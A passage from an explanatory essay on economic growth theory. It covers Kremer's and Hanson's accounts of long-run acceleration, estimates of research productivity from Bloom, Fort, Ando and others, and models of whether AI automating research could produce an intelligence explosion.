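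Roodman does not take the date literally. He argues that acceleration is easier to explain in theory than two centuries of steady growth, which could be a temporary departure from the longer pattern. In one of his simulations, growth uses up natural resources and output collapses to zero instead of exploding. He concludes that the economy may be less stable than its recent record suggests. That is a good reason not to assume that 2 per cent growth will last forever. But the demographic transition removed the mechanism behind the old acceleration, so the old curve is a poor basis for forecasting unless something else, such as AI, takes over the role of population growth.

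### A few exponential eras

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fits much the same history without continuous acceleration. In his account the economy grows at a constant rate for a long time, until a faster way of growing, which started small, becomes large enough to dominate. His preferred version has three modes:

| Mode | Output doubles every | Becomes dominant |
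|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

Hanson's model of successive growth eras has an average error of 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison gives Hanson's model an advantage, because it has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has only three. The model also implies growth of between 5 and 6 per cent a year around 2020, halfway through the slow change from farming to industry, and actual growth has been well below that. A version that adds four modes together fits nearly as well and gives industry a more believable doubling time of 15 years, but its fourth mode, which doubles every 58 years, seems mainly to smooth the transition.

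Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may be unable to start until the economy reaches a certain size. That size would be a threshold in the level of a stock, like Kauffman's. If the next transition resembles the earlier ones, it might come within a century, and output would then double every one to three weeks. This extrapolates from two transitions, or three if we count the growth of animal brains before humans. Roodman points out that an infinite series of such eras would also lead to a singularity, because each would be far shorter than the last. The two accounts therefore differ mainly over what happens between the jumps.

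### How much of the early data is guesswork?

All these tests draw on the same few estimates. Kremer's three figures for dates before 10,000 BC all come from a 1960 magazine article. Hanson dismisses them as forty-year-old speculations and uses newer ones, including a 1984 estimate of half a million people between 1,000,000 and 500,000 BC. But Roodman noticed that multiplying the area and population density behind that estimate gives 9.65 million.

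Later figures are better, but they are not independent. Published series rarely differ by more than 30 per cent where they overlap, largely because their compilers copied and adjusted one another's numbers. One widely used database gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 75 per cent for AD 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BC.

Estimates of early output are also partly based on the theory they are used to test. DeLong (1998) extended world output back to one million BC by assuming that income per person had the same relationship to population growth as it did between about 1850 and 1950, and Hanson used the resulting series. Roodman rejects that method, but he assumes an income of $400 per person for 10,000 BC and earlier, and fills gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. Estimates of world output before 1500 therefore mostly reflect estimates of world population.

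The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that such data can't distinguish steady acceleration from a long period of slow growth followed by a one-off industrial revolution. The population figures support him. Between 4000 BC and AD 1, population grew from 7 million to 170 million, a rate of 0.08 per cent a year. Between AD 1 and 1500 it grew by 0.06 per cent a year, although the world had many times more potential inventors. Kremer finds that growth accelerated from 0.037 to 0.073 per cent a year because he compares the period from 10,000 BC to AD 1 with the period from AD 1 to 1600. The first period includes several thousand years of very slow growth before farming had spread widely, and the second includes the sixteenth century, when population grew quickly.

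Kremer replies that plagues and wars hide the trend over short periods. The Black Death killed a third of Europe's people, and the Mongol conquests cut China's population from 115 million to 86 million. He adds that random errors in the data would work against his theory. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth up to the next date looks too fast, which makes small populations appear to grow quickly. He also prefers a single mechanism grounded in economic theory to a list of special events.

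These replies show that growth could have accelerated continuously despite the flat stretch, but they don't make that more likely than a few separate eras. Shared errors are a bigger worry than random ones, because compilers who copy one another repeat the same mistakes. The isolated societies remain the best evidence that population mattered before 1500, because the argument depends only on their rough ranking, not on exact growth rates.

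### One curve, several explanations

Different processes can produce the same hockey-stick curve. In Kremer's model, population grows at a rate proportional to its square, because more people find more ideas. If goods combine in pairs with a constant success rate, the number of goods also grows at a rate proportional to its square, regardless of the number of people. Both follow C/(t* − t), so measuring the curve more accurately could not show which process produced it.

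In another of Kremer's examples, φ is 4 and λ is 0, so population has no effect on technology, but population growth is still proportional to population. He can reject this version only with other evidence. Under it, a doubling of technology would have multiplied technology's growth rate by eight, and nothing like that happened after the Second World War. A sum of a few exponentials can also come close to the same curve. A theory of special causes, such as those that Koppl and colleagues set out to replace, can do so too if each cause can raise the growth rate at a date chosen to fit the data.

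To tell whether population or the combining of existing tools drove innovation, we need cases where the two varied separately. Rising seas created one such case by cutting off societies of different sizes from each other. If these societies began with similar tools, a theory based only on combinations predicts similar progress everywhere, but the larger populations progressed further. This supports the population explanation, unless larger regions also had more materials to combine.

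Sudden losses of population could provide another test. The Black Death killed many potential inventors but destroyed few techniques. Invention should have slowed by about a third until population recovered if it depends on the number of people, but continued at the same pace if it depends only on the number of things to combine. To check this, historians would need a list of dated inventions that does not simply reflect how many documents survive from each century. The period since 1970 is easier to observe. Population growth has slowed while the variety of goods has kept increasing. If the number of inventors did not limit combination, progress should still be accelerating, but growth in the leading economies has not sped up.

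The separate-eras and continuous-acceleration views differ most in their predictions for the farming era, when growth should have been roughly constant under the first view but should have risen with population under the second. Archaeologists could help settle which is right by estimating population independently in several regions, for example from the size and number of settlements. Existing regional series are not good enough. Roodman considered testing his model on them, but Eurasia dominates the world total, and his main source gives only seven figures for the Americas up to 1500.

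Special causes are the hardest to test. Ideally, we would compare regions that had similar populations and technology but differed in the proposed cause, such as secure property rights, and see which took off first. But after about 1500, ideas and goods moved between continents, and countries that industrialised after Britain could copy British machines, so their take-offs were not independent of Britain's.

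## Measuring whether ideas get harder to find

For recent decades, economists have figures for research spending, so they can estimate β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, by comparing how fast a technology improves with how fast research effort on it grows. Estimates based on population and output over thousands of years can't isolate the effect of research, because nobody recorded how much of it people did.

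### From transistors to β

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known estimates. It defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort devoted to it. If λ is 1, the idea production function makes research productivity equal to θ/A^β, which falls by about β per cent whenever the technology improves by 1 per cent. So β is the yearly percentage fall in research productivity divided by the technology's yearly percentage growth, and r is 1/β.

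In the 2017 working paper that preceded the article, Bloom and colleagues apply this to computer chips. They measure technology by the number of transistors on a chip, which has doubled about every two years since 1971. This is a steady growth rate of 35 per cent a year with continuous compounding.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort on computer chips by adding up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment suppliers, then dividing it by the average income of American men with college degrees. This gives the number of researchers the money could have paid for. Dividing by consumer prices instead would overstate the growth in effort, because real wages rise as technology improves. A laboratory that kept the same 100 researchers while their real wages doubled would appear to have doubled its effort.

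Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or by 6.8 per cent a year. Since chip density kept growing at the same rate, 35 per cent a year, research productivity fell by a factor of 18. β is therefore 6.8/35, or about 0.2, and r is about 5.

The size of the fall depends on which research is included. Research productivity fell 8-fold if each firm's spending is counted only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, and 26-fold on a broader measure. It fell 347-fold if only Intel's spending is counted, but Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth. Even with that figure, r is about 2.6.

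For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues use total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that produce it and has grown by about 1.5 per cent a year. They measure effort by investment in intellectual property, mainly research but also software, books and films. Effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while total factor productivity growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Dividing the fall in research productivity, just over 5 per cent a year, by the 1.5 per cent growth in total factor productivity gives a β of 3.4 and an r of about 0.3.

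With an r of 0.3, permanently doubling research effort would eventually make productivity about 23 per cent higher than otherwise. Growth would slow even if research effort rose in step with productivity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) instead uses r for 1 + λ − β, which would be −1.4 here. Both versions of r exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so both give the same condition for accelerating progress.

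### Crops, medicine and firms

The table shows some of the other 2017 estimates, again taking λ as 1.

| Measure of technology | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Chip density | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yield, seed research only | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn yield, with crop protection research | −6.2% | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Cotton yield, seed research only | −3.4% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
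| Cotton yield, with crop protection research | +1.3% | −0.9 | – |
| Sales of listed firms | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Market value of listed firms | −9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, yet β is much lower for chips. Chip density grew so much that research productivity fell only slightly for each percentage gain in density. Bloom and colleagues suggest that firms accepted the falling productivity because demand for better chips was growing so fast.

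The crop estimates depend heavily on whether research on pesticides and herbicides counts as effort to raise yields. Between 1969 and 2009, research effort on corn rose 23-fold if this research is excluded and 5.3-fold if it is included. For cotton, including it turns a decline in research productivity into a rise.

Bloom and colleagues do not estimate β for medicine, because life expectancy tends to rise by a fixed number of years per decade rather than a fixed percentage. They found that drug companies' research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs approved per unit of effort fell by a factor of 5. For cancer, they counted the years of life saved by lower death rates and measured effort by scientific publications. Between 1975 and 2006, years saved per publication fell by a factor of 1.2, while years saved per published clinical trial fell by a factor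 of 4.8. Research productivity rose by both measures until the mid-1980s and then fell, so discoveries in a field may become easier before they become harder.

Sales growth per unit of research effort at publicly listed firms fell by a factor of 9 over three decades. Bloom and colleagues left out decades in which a firm's sales shrank, but the measure still fell by a factor of about 8 when they included these cases and counted any growth below 1 per cent a year as 1 per cent. A more serious problem is that companies often list their shares when they are growing unusually fast, so their growth would tend to slow even if research got no harder. Boeing and Hünermund also found declines among firms in China and Germany, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Is research productivity declining in China and Germany?* (2020).

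### More patents for each research dollar

For research to raise growth, it has to produce ideas, and those ideas have to raise output. Comparing research effort with growth measures the two steps together. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) examine them separately in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They matched patents to records of American firms, including small and unlisted ones, from 1977 to 2021.

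Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Among listed firms the ratio fell, but these firms' share of American patents also fell, from 63 to 55 per cent. Across all firms, citations and breakthrough patents per research dollar also ended higher than they began, although breakthroughs surged during the computer and internet boom and then fell.

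Fort and colleagues also estimated how a firm's patenting changes when it spends more on research. In the late 1970s, a 10 per cent increase in spending was associated with about 2.5 per cent more patents. By the 2010s, the same increase was associated with nearly 5 per cent more.

These results are compatible with a positive β, because patents per dollar measure the number of new ideas, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth. Suppose λ is 1 and the stock of ideas tripled while patents per dollar rose by 50%. Since new ideas per unit of research are proportional to A^φ, φ would be ln 1.5/ln 3, or about 0.37, and r would be about 1.6. Each patent would require less research spending than before, but growth would still slow if research effort stopped rising.

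The firm-level estimates are also closer to λ than to φ. Fort and colleagues include a separate term for each five-year period to capture everything that affects all firms at once, including the growing stock of ideas. These terms show a statistically significant long-run decline in only two of 18 versions of the analysis. But one of those two relates patents granted to research spending, which is the most direct test of whether ideas are getting harder to find.

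The second step, from ideas to output, did not weaken either. Between 1977 and 1982, each additional 10 percentage points of growth in a firm's stock of patents was associated with an additional 1.2 points of growth in sales per worker. Between 2012 and 2017, the figure was 3.7 points. The decline was in the part of growth that firms' own patents don't explain. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because large companies exclude competitors, but they do not test this explanation.

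Whether ideas get harder to find would be difficult to test, since economists disagree about how much firms gain from others' research. The review *What do we know about R&D spillovers and productivity?* found a positive average effect across many studies, but the effect was too small to matter in practice among studies with adequate statistical power.

Fort and colleagues dispute the explanation for falling research productivity more than the fall itself. In their own data, research spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat.

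### Higher returns for the firms that do research

In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) point out that managers would surely notice if their research became 8 to 10 per cent less productive every year. We might expect them to cut research spending, but they have increased it. Using census data on American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, Ando and colleagues found that a given percentage increase in research went with a larger increase in output than before. The extra revenue from another dollar of accumulated research roughly doubled.

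Ando and colleagues explain the doubling by faster obsolescence. Suppose the interest rate is 5 per cent and a firm's past research loses 15 per cent of its value each year. New research then has to return at least 20 per cent a year to be worthwhile. If firms instead stop investing when returns fall to 40 per cent, and the interest rate is still 5 per cent, research must be losing 35 per cent of its value each year. Interest rates and the after-tax cost of research fell over the period, so obsolescence would have to have risen even more. They also found signs that rivals' research increasingly discourages firms from doing their own.

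A firm can earn high returns even when percentage growth is getting harder to achieve. A firm with sales of $1 billion might employ 100 researchers, whose work raises sales by 1 per cent, or $10 million. If the firm triples in size and needs 300 researchers to raise sales by 1 per cent, they add $30 million. Each researcher still brings in $100,000, so the manager has no reason to cut the research budget. But research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, has fallen by two-thirds.

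Faster obsolescence also makes private returns a poor guide to overall progress. When a new smartphone takes most of its sales from an older one, the successful firm's revenue rises by much more than the economy's output. The results for manufacturing may not apply elsewhere, since Fort and colleagues found that manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 per cent in the 1970s to 12 per cent in the 2010s.

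### Are the extra researchers as good?

Research productivity can also fall when new researchers are less productive than existing ones. Suppose 100 researchers make one discovery each per year, and a country hires another 100 who are half as productive. The number of researchers doubles but annual discoveries rise only to 150, so output per researcher falls by a quarter even though ideas are no harder to find.

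Fort and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu in which this kind of selection lowers research productivity by reducing the average ability of researchers as more workers move from production into research. This decline lasts only while the share of workers in research is rising.

Bloom and colleagues partly allow for differences in talent by measuring research effort as spending divided by college graduates' income, instead of counting researchers. If a second hundred researchers are half as productive as the first hundred and earn half as much, measured effort and output both rise by 50 per cent, so measured research productivity stays the same. But this works only if salaries reflect research ability. The average graduate may also have become less able as more people went to college, in which case dividing by graduates' income overstates the growth of effort. Bloom and colleagues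 got similar results when they divided by output per person instead.

A fall in researchers' average talent is unlikely to explain most of the decline in research productivity. Research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s. Even if all the added effort were only a quarter as productive as the original effort, effective research would still have grown 6.5-fold.

Equally talented researchers may also need more training than they used to. Benjamin Jones, a different economist from Charles Jones, found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patents later in life and working in larger teams. The need for more training is one way a growing stock of knowledge can make ideas harder to find, so economists should not remove its effect from β.

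### Why λ and φ are hard to separate

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (*Estimating Idea Production*, 2024) survey methods for estimating the idea production function and warn that the results can be highly uncertain or unreliable. One reason is that research effort and the stock of ideas have both risen fairly steadily. If growth stays constant while effort rises, λ may be low or β may be high.

Growth is constant when λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. The table applies this condition to the United States, with research effort growing at 4.3 per cent a year and productivity at 1.5 per cent.

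| λ | β | φ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | −1.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

All three rows fit the trend equally well. The ratio r is the same in each because it equals the growth of technology divided by the growth of effort. It is slightly higher than the earlier 0.3 because this calculation ignores the slowdown in productivity growth. We can therefore estimate r from steady trends without learning much about λ or φ.

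Separate estimates of the two exponents vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of λ from 0.10 to 0.85 and of φ from 0.02 to 1.44. The estimates of φ fall on both sides of 1, the threshold for explosive growth.

Averaging many studies doesn't solve the problem. Neves and Sequeira (2018), in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, combined published estimates and found an average φ slightly below 1. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) found an average λ of about 0.2, along with some evidence that journals favour certain results. When φ is close to 1, a small error in it has a large effect on r. With λ at 0.2, r is 2 if φ is 0.9, 1 if φ is 0.8, and 0.5 if φ is 0.6.

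A φ of 0.9 also fits American history poorly. With λ at 0.2 and effort growing by 4.3 per cent a year, productivity growth that started at 1.5 per cent would have risen to about 2.5 per cent after 80 years, but it slowed instead. Many of the studies may overestimate φ because they use the stock of past patents as their measure of knowledge. A country whose laws or habits encourage patenting will have a large stock of patents and many new ones, even if the old patents don't help anyone invent. Neves and Sequeira did find lower estimates in studies that measured knowledge in other ways, and in studies limited to rich countries.

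A sudden change in research effort could help separate the exponents. The stock of ideas would have little time to change, so the immediate response would mostly reflect λ. But this short-run λ may be lower than the long-run one. If a government doubles research funding in a single year, laboratories may have to hire less suitable people and may duplicate one another's projects. They can avoid much of this if funding doubles over twenty years.

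### Ideas have no natural unit

Whether ideas seem to be getting harder to find can depend on the measure used. An essay published by the OECD gives the example of corn in the United States, where agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008 and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Since yields started at around 100 bushels and ended near 150, annual growth slowed from 1.5 to 1 per cent. The same research effort added as many bushels each year as before, but a smaller percentage. Bloom and colleagues accept this point and suggest that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

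Like φ, r depends on the choice of measure even when every measure grows exponentially. Suppose that the number of researchers working on a machine grows by 4 per cent a year and the machine's speed grows by 6 per cent. The value of its output rises with the square root of its speed, or by 3 per cent a year. Researchers' real wages rise by 2 per cent a year, so research spending, adjusted only for inflation, rises by 6 per cent.

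| Measure of technology | r, counting researchers | r, using inflation-adjusted spending |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.5 | 1 |
| Value of output | 0.75 | 0.5 |

All four figures describe the same machine and the same research. To predict whether progress will accelerate, we have to use the measure of technology that research effort would rise with. That measure is speed if faster machines let people do proportionally more research, or value if firms spend a fixed share of that value on research. The number of transistors can double without economic value doubling, so the r of 5 for chips doesn't show that the economy would accelerate if firms reinvested their gains from better chips.

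### Gains and research that the statistics miss

Productivity statistics leave out some benefits of research. Longer lives add little to measured output, and statisticians find it hard to value new products or free online services. If true productivity growth had been 2.5 per cent a year instead of 1.5, with the same proportional slowdown, β would fall from 3.4 to about 2 and r would rise to 0.5.

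But unmeasured gains are not plausibly large enough for research productivity to have stayed constant. If growth was 1.5 per cent a year in the 1930s, a 23-fold rise in research effort at constant productivity would have raised it to about 35 per cent today, and statisticians would have to be missing nearly all of that growth.

Statistics can also undercount research, especially in early years when fewer firms had formal research departments. If official figures missed half the research done in the 1930s but none of it today, effort has risen about 11-fold instead of 23-fold. β would then be about 2.8 and r about 0.36. American firms also use foreign ideas, but Bloom and colleagues leave foreign research out of their estimate for the whole economy.

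### Cause, effect and delay

Estimates of λ can be too high because firms put more money into a field when they see promising opportunities there. Suppose a new instrument makes each researcher twice as productive and firms respond by doubling the number of researchers, so discoveries quadruple. An economist who didn't know about the instrument would attribute the whole increase to the extra researchers and estimate a λ of 2, when the true value was 1. Estimates can also be too low, as when a government spends more on a disease because treatments are not working.

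Fort and colleagues compare each firm with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between firms but not changes in their opportunities. They do not present their estimates as causal. Ando and colleagues also use instrumental variables, a method meant to isolate changes in research spending that are unrelated to how promising the research is.

Growth may also have slowed for reasons other than the difficulty of research. Fort and colleagues object that economists can always fit the record by choosing a different β for each industry and period. They list regulation and weaker competition among the other possible causes of the slowdown. If such changes made research 1 per cent less effective each year, β for the American economy would be about 2.7 instead of 3.4, and r would be about 0.37.

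Research also takes years to affect output. The average patent in Fort and colleagues' data took 2.6 years from application to approval, and the wider economic effects can take decades. The delay hardly matters for long-run estimates of r. If effort grows steadily at 4.3 per cent a year, effort 20 years ago was 58 per cent lower than today's but growing at the same rate. Delays matter much more when economists use sudden changes to separate λ from φ, because they may look for the effect in the wrong years.

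### Beyond the observed range

Research effort has had to increase greatly to keep percentage growth steady, both in the American economy as a whole and in most of the cases economists have examined. Recent critics dispute the reason for this pattern but not the pattern itself. The exact exponent is much less certain, and it may not hold outside the conditions in which economists estimated it.

In Kremer's model, population growth could accelerate only if r was above one-third. The modern estimate for the United States is between 0.3 and 0.35, which would have produced very little acceleration or none. If Kremer's explanation of the long acceleration before the twentieth century is right, r was probably higher then, or the two periods need different measures of research.

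A sudden expansion of research would be even further outside the conditions covered by these data, in most of which research effort grew by less than 10 per cent a year. Suppose research effort increased tenfold in one year and stayed on that higher path. If λ is 1 and β is 2.9, productivity growth would jump from 1.5 to 15 per cent a year, then fade quickly as new ideas became harder to find. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.57, growth would rise only to about 2.4 per cent but fade more slowly. Both pairs of values fit the past trend and imply that productivity would eventually be about 2.2 times as high as without the expansion.

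## What changes if machines do the research

The idea production function takes research effort as given. In the United States, research effort grew for decades because firms and governments paid for more of it, yet productivity growth slowed. If AI systems do the research, better technology can itself increase research effort. Progress can then accelerate even though ideas keep getting harder to find at the same rate.

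### Software that improves software

Suppose a company has a fixed number of computers, and AI does all its research on AI. Let A be the quality of its software, measured so that doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much research. Research effort S is then kA, where k is a constant that depends on how many computers there are. Putting this into the idea production function gives

dA/dt = θ·(kA)^λ·A^(1−β)

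and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = c·A^(λ−β), where c = θ·k^λ

Improving software adds research effort, which raises the growth rate through λ, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which lowers the growth rate through β. Growth speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1 and fades if r is below 1.

The table shows how many months each doubling of A takes if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

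| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 16.2 | 12 | 10.2 |
| 3rd | 21.7 | 12 | 8.7 |
| 4th | 29.3 | 12 | 7.4 |
| 5th | 39.4 | 12 | 6.3 |
| 10th | 174 | 12 | 2.8 |

Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take 5.4 years if r is 1.3 and 53 years if r is 0.7.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies this equation to AI research. It defines an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. Its example uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A then raises the growth rate by 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. The growth rate is ten times as high after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, reaching that rate takes about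 17 months. Progress that originally took a year then takes about five weeks.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on λ − β. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. Growth theorists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If we keep r the same and lower λ to 1, λ − β falls to 0.28, and a tenfold speed-up takes about 12 doublings and 23 months.

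The assumption that research effort rises in step with A is also open to doubt. It is most plausible when software improves by needing less computing power, because the same computers can then run more copies. If the software instead becomes more capable, each copy is better but the number of copies stays the same. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A, and call this potentially questionable. The true effect could be larger, since even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one.

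Full automation would also sharply increase research effort before the feedback loop had any effect. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that a model needs about 500,000 to do a day of a researcher's work. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that frontier AI companies employ. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert costs no more to run than today's systems.

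A jump in research effort matters even if r is below 1. Suppose that software quality has been doubling every year, that r is 0.7 and λ is 1, and that automation multiplies research effort by ten. Growth becomes ten times as fast, then slows, returning to its old rate after about three years. By then the software is 215 times better, whereas at the old pace it would have been about eight times better.

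### Enough doublings, without infinity

When r is above 1, the equation predicts that growth becomes infinite at a finite time, t*. The growth rate at time t is its initial value divided by 1 − t/t*, so growth is twice as fast as at the start when half of that time has passed, and ten times as fast when nine-tenths has passed. In the example from Chan and colleagues, the tenfold speed-up comes after 17 months, and software quality would become infinite after about 19 months. The 17-month figure therefore relies on the equation holding until about two months before it predicts something impossible.

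A sharp speed-up requires r to stay above 1 for enough doublings, but it doesn't require the infinity. The number of doublings needed depends on λ − β. The table's last column assumes that software can become only 100 times better before r falls to 1.

| λ − β | Doublings for tenfold speed | Improvement in software by then | Speed-up if software improves only 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33 | 10 billion-fold | 1.6 times |
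| 0.2 | 17 | 100,000-fold | 2.5 times |
| 0.39 | 8.5 | 370-fold | 6 times |
| 1 | 3.3 | 10-fold | 100 times |

If r is only slightly above 1, software would have to become billions of times better before progress became ten times as fast, so that is weak grounds for expecting an explosion. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 because software will run into computational and physical limits, but nobody knows how much it can improve before then.

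Ord gives another reason why accelerating progress need not become infinite in a finite time. Each AI system takes time to build and test before it can help with the next one, so the loop runs in steps, whose length Ord calls the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many steps fit into any finite period, and A stays finite at every date however much each step adds. A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely.

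Growth can still speed up enormously as the steps get shorter. Suppose each step makes software 50 per cent better, and AI shortens the steps from a year to a month, but no further. Growth rises from 50 per cent a year to about 130-fold a year, then stays there until software approaches some limit. Ord expects this sequence, with a superexponential phase between a slow exponential and a fast one. He adds that AI could be dangerous even if the curve kept its shape, since a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

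### When machines make everything

An older version of the argument concerns the whole economy. In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson asked whether world output, then growing by about 3 per cent a year, could grow by more than 30 per cent a year before 2100. Davidson argued that AI could restore the feedback that ended when richer families began to have fewer children. More ideas would lead to more output, which would pay for more AI systems, which would find more ideas.

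Davidson cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90 per cent likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5 per cent a year until 2100. But the experts were shown only twentieth-century growth rates, and were not asked about AI. Davidson concluded that explosive growth was "plausible but far from certain", and that stagnation was plausible too.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, set out the mathematics. In an ordinary economy, returns to capital diminish because extra machines have too few workers to go with them. If machines can do every task, including making more machines, twice as many machines produce twice as much, so output is Y = A·K. Here A is the technology of the whole economy and K is capital. If people invest a share s of output and a share δ of capital wears out each year, then

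growth rate of K = s·A − δ

growth rate of Y = growth rate of A + s·A − δ

The level of technology now determines the growth rate of output. Suppose people invest 20 per cent of output, each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, and 6 per cent of capital wears out each year. (The chapter's printed formula leaves out this last term, δ.) Capital then grows by 4 per cent a year. If technology doubles and then stops improving, capital grows by 14 per cent a year from then on.

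Growth therefore accelerates even if people still do all the research. If they raise A by 2 per cent a year, output growth is 6 per cent at first, 16 per cent after 35 years and 36 per cent after 70. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion, in which growth rates rise without limit but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

Automating research as well produces a Type II explosion. Research effort rises in step with capital, so the growth rate of A is proportional to K^λ/A^β. This rate increases whenever λ times the growth rate of K exceeds β times the growth rate of A. Capital grows at the rate s·A − δ, which rises without limit as technology improves, so no finite β can stop growth from accelerating.

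We can also find the speed. If wear is small enough to ignore, the growth rate of A ends up proportional to A, and therefore grows at the same percentage rate as A does. That means growth rate of A = λ·s·A − β × growth rate of A, or

growth rate of A = λ·s·A/(1 + β)

This is the simple growth equation with p = 2, for any positive λ. The difficulty of finding ideas slows the process but can't stop it. If λ = 1 and β = 2.9, which fit the American record, and capital starts out growing by 10 per cent a year, technology grows by about 2.6 per cent a year at first and the blow-up comes after 39 years. With the same λ and β, growth from the software loop would slow quickly, since each doubling would take 3.7 times as long as the one before.

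The thresholds differ because an improvement in technology raises the level of research effort in the software loop, but raises its growth rate if machines can make everything. In the software loop, doubling A doubles research effort, which then stays constant until A rises again. Machines that can make everything can also make more machines, so research effort grows exponentially even without new ideas, and each new idea speeds up that growth.

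Most economies would lie somewhere in between, because people, land or ore would remain scarce. Suppose output is A·K^a, with some other input fixed. In steady growth capital rises in step with output, so it grows 1/(1 − a) times as fast as technology. If machines do all the research, growth accelerates when

r > 1 − a

When a = 0, machines do only the research and the threshold is 1, as in the software loop. When a = 1, the threshold is 0. The same formula gives Kremer's threshold of 1/3 when people take the place of machines and a = 2/3.

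Aghion and colleagues give a more general condition that covers partly automated research too. Let a and b be the shares of goods production and research that machines do, and let σ again be the strength of the effect of ideas on output. A Type II explosion then occurs if

σ·b / [(1 − a)·β] > 1

If a, b and β are all one half, this requires σ to be above one half, so an explosion is possible when half of all tasks still need people. But the American estimates make an explosion much harder. With β = 2.9 and σ = 1, even if machines do all the research, they must also do more than 66 per cent of goods production. If they do only half the research, they must do more than 83 per cent of goods production.

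### Research that helps other research

A loop can also run through several fields. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models research sectors that feed back on one another, with AI as one sector in the wider economy. Chan and colleagues explain that the paper gives conditions under which automated research labour and output become infinite in finite time.

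Suppose machines do all the research on both software and computer hardware. Better software lets each computer do more research, and better hardware provides more computing power, so research effort grows at the sum of the two technologies' growth rates. In steady growth, each technology grows at its own r times the growth rate of research effort. Research effort would then have to grow at (r for software + r for hardware) times its own rate, which is possible only if the two r values add up to 1. If they add up to more, progress accelerates. With an r of 0.7 for software and 0.4 for hardware, growth would fade if either loop ran alone, but it accelerates when they run together.

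The links make an explosion more likely only if they run in both directions. If better software speeds up drug research but better drugs don't help improve software, the drug industry advances faster but an explosion is no more likely. A link can also be strong but slow. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because companies can use an improved AI system almost at once, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

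The r for adding researchers to a fixed stock of equipment must be lower than Bloom and colleagues' r of 5 for chips. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom's team measured research in dollars, which also buy equipment. Hardware alone might therefore not clear the threshold as easily as an r of 5 would suggest.

The calibration of such models depends on how fast human research effort has grown. According to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors estimate that AI laboratories' staff has grown by about 140 per cent a year since ChatGPT's release in 2022. Since r is the growth of technology divided by the growth of effort, software would need to have improved about 2.4-fold a year for r to be 1, a rate that would be extremely fast in a field such as agriculture.

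### The tasks that machines can't do

The condition for partial automation assumes that plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work to a considerable extent, but often it can't. A laboratory that analyses data a million times faster still has to wait if only a person can decide which experiment to run.

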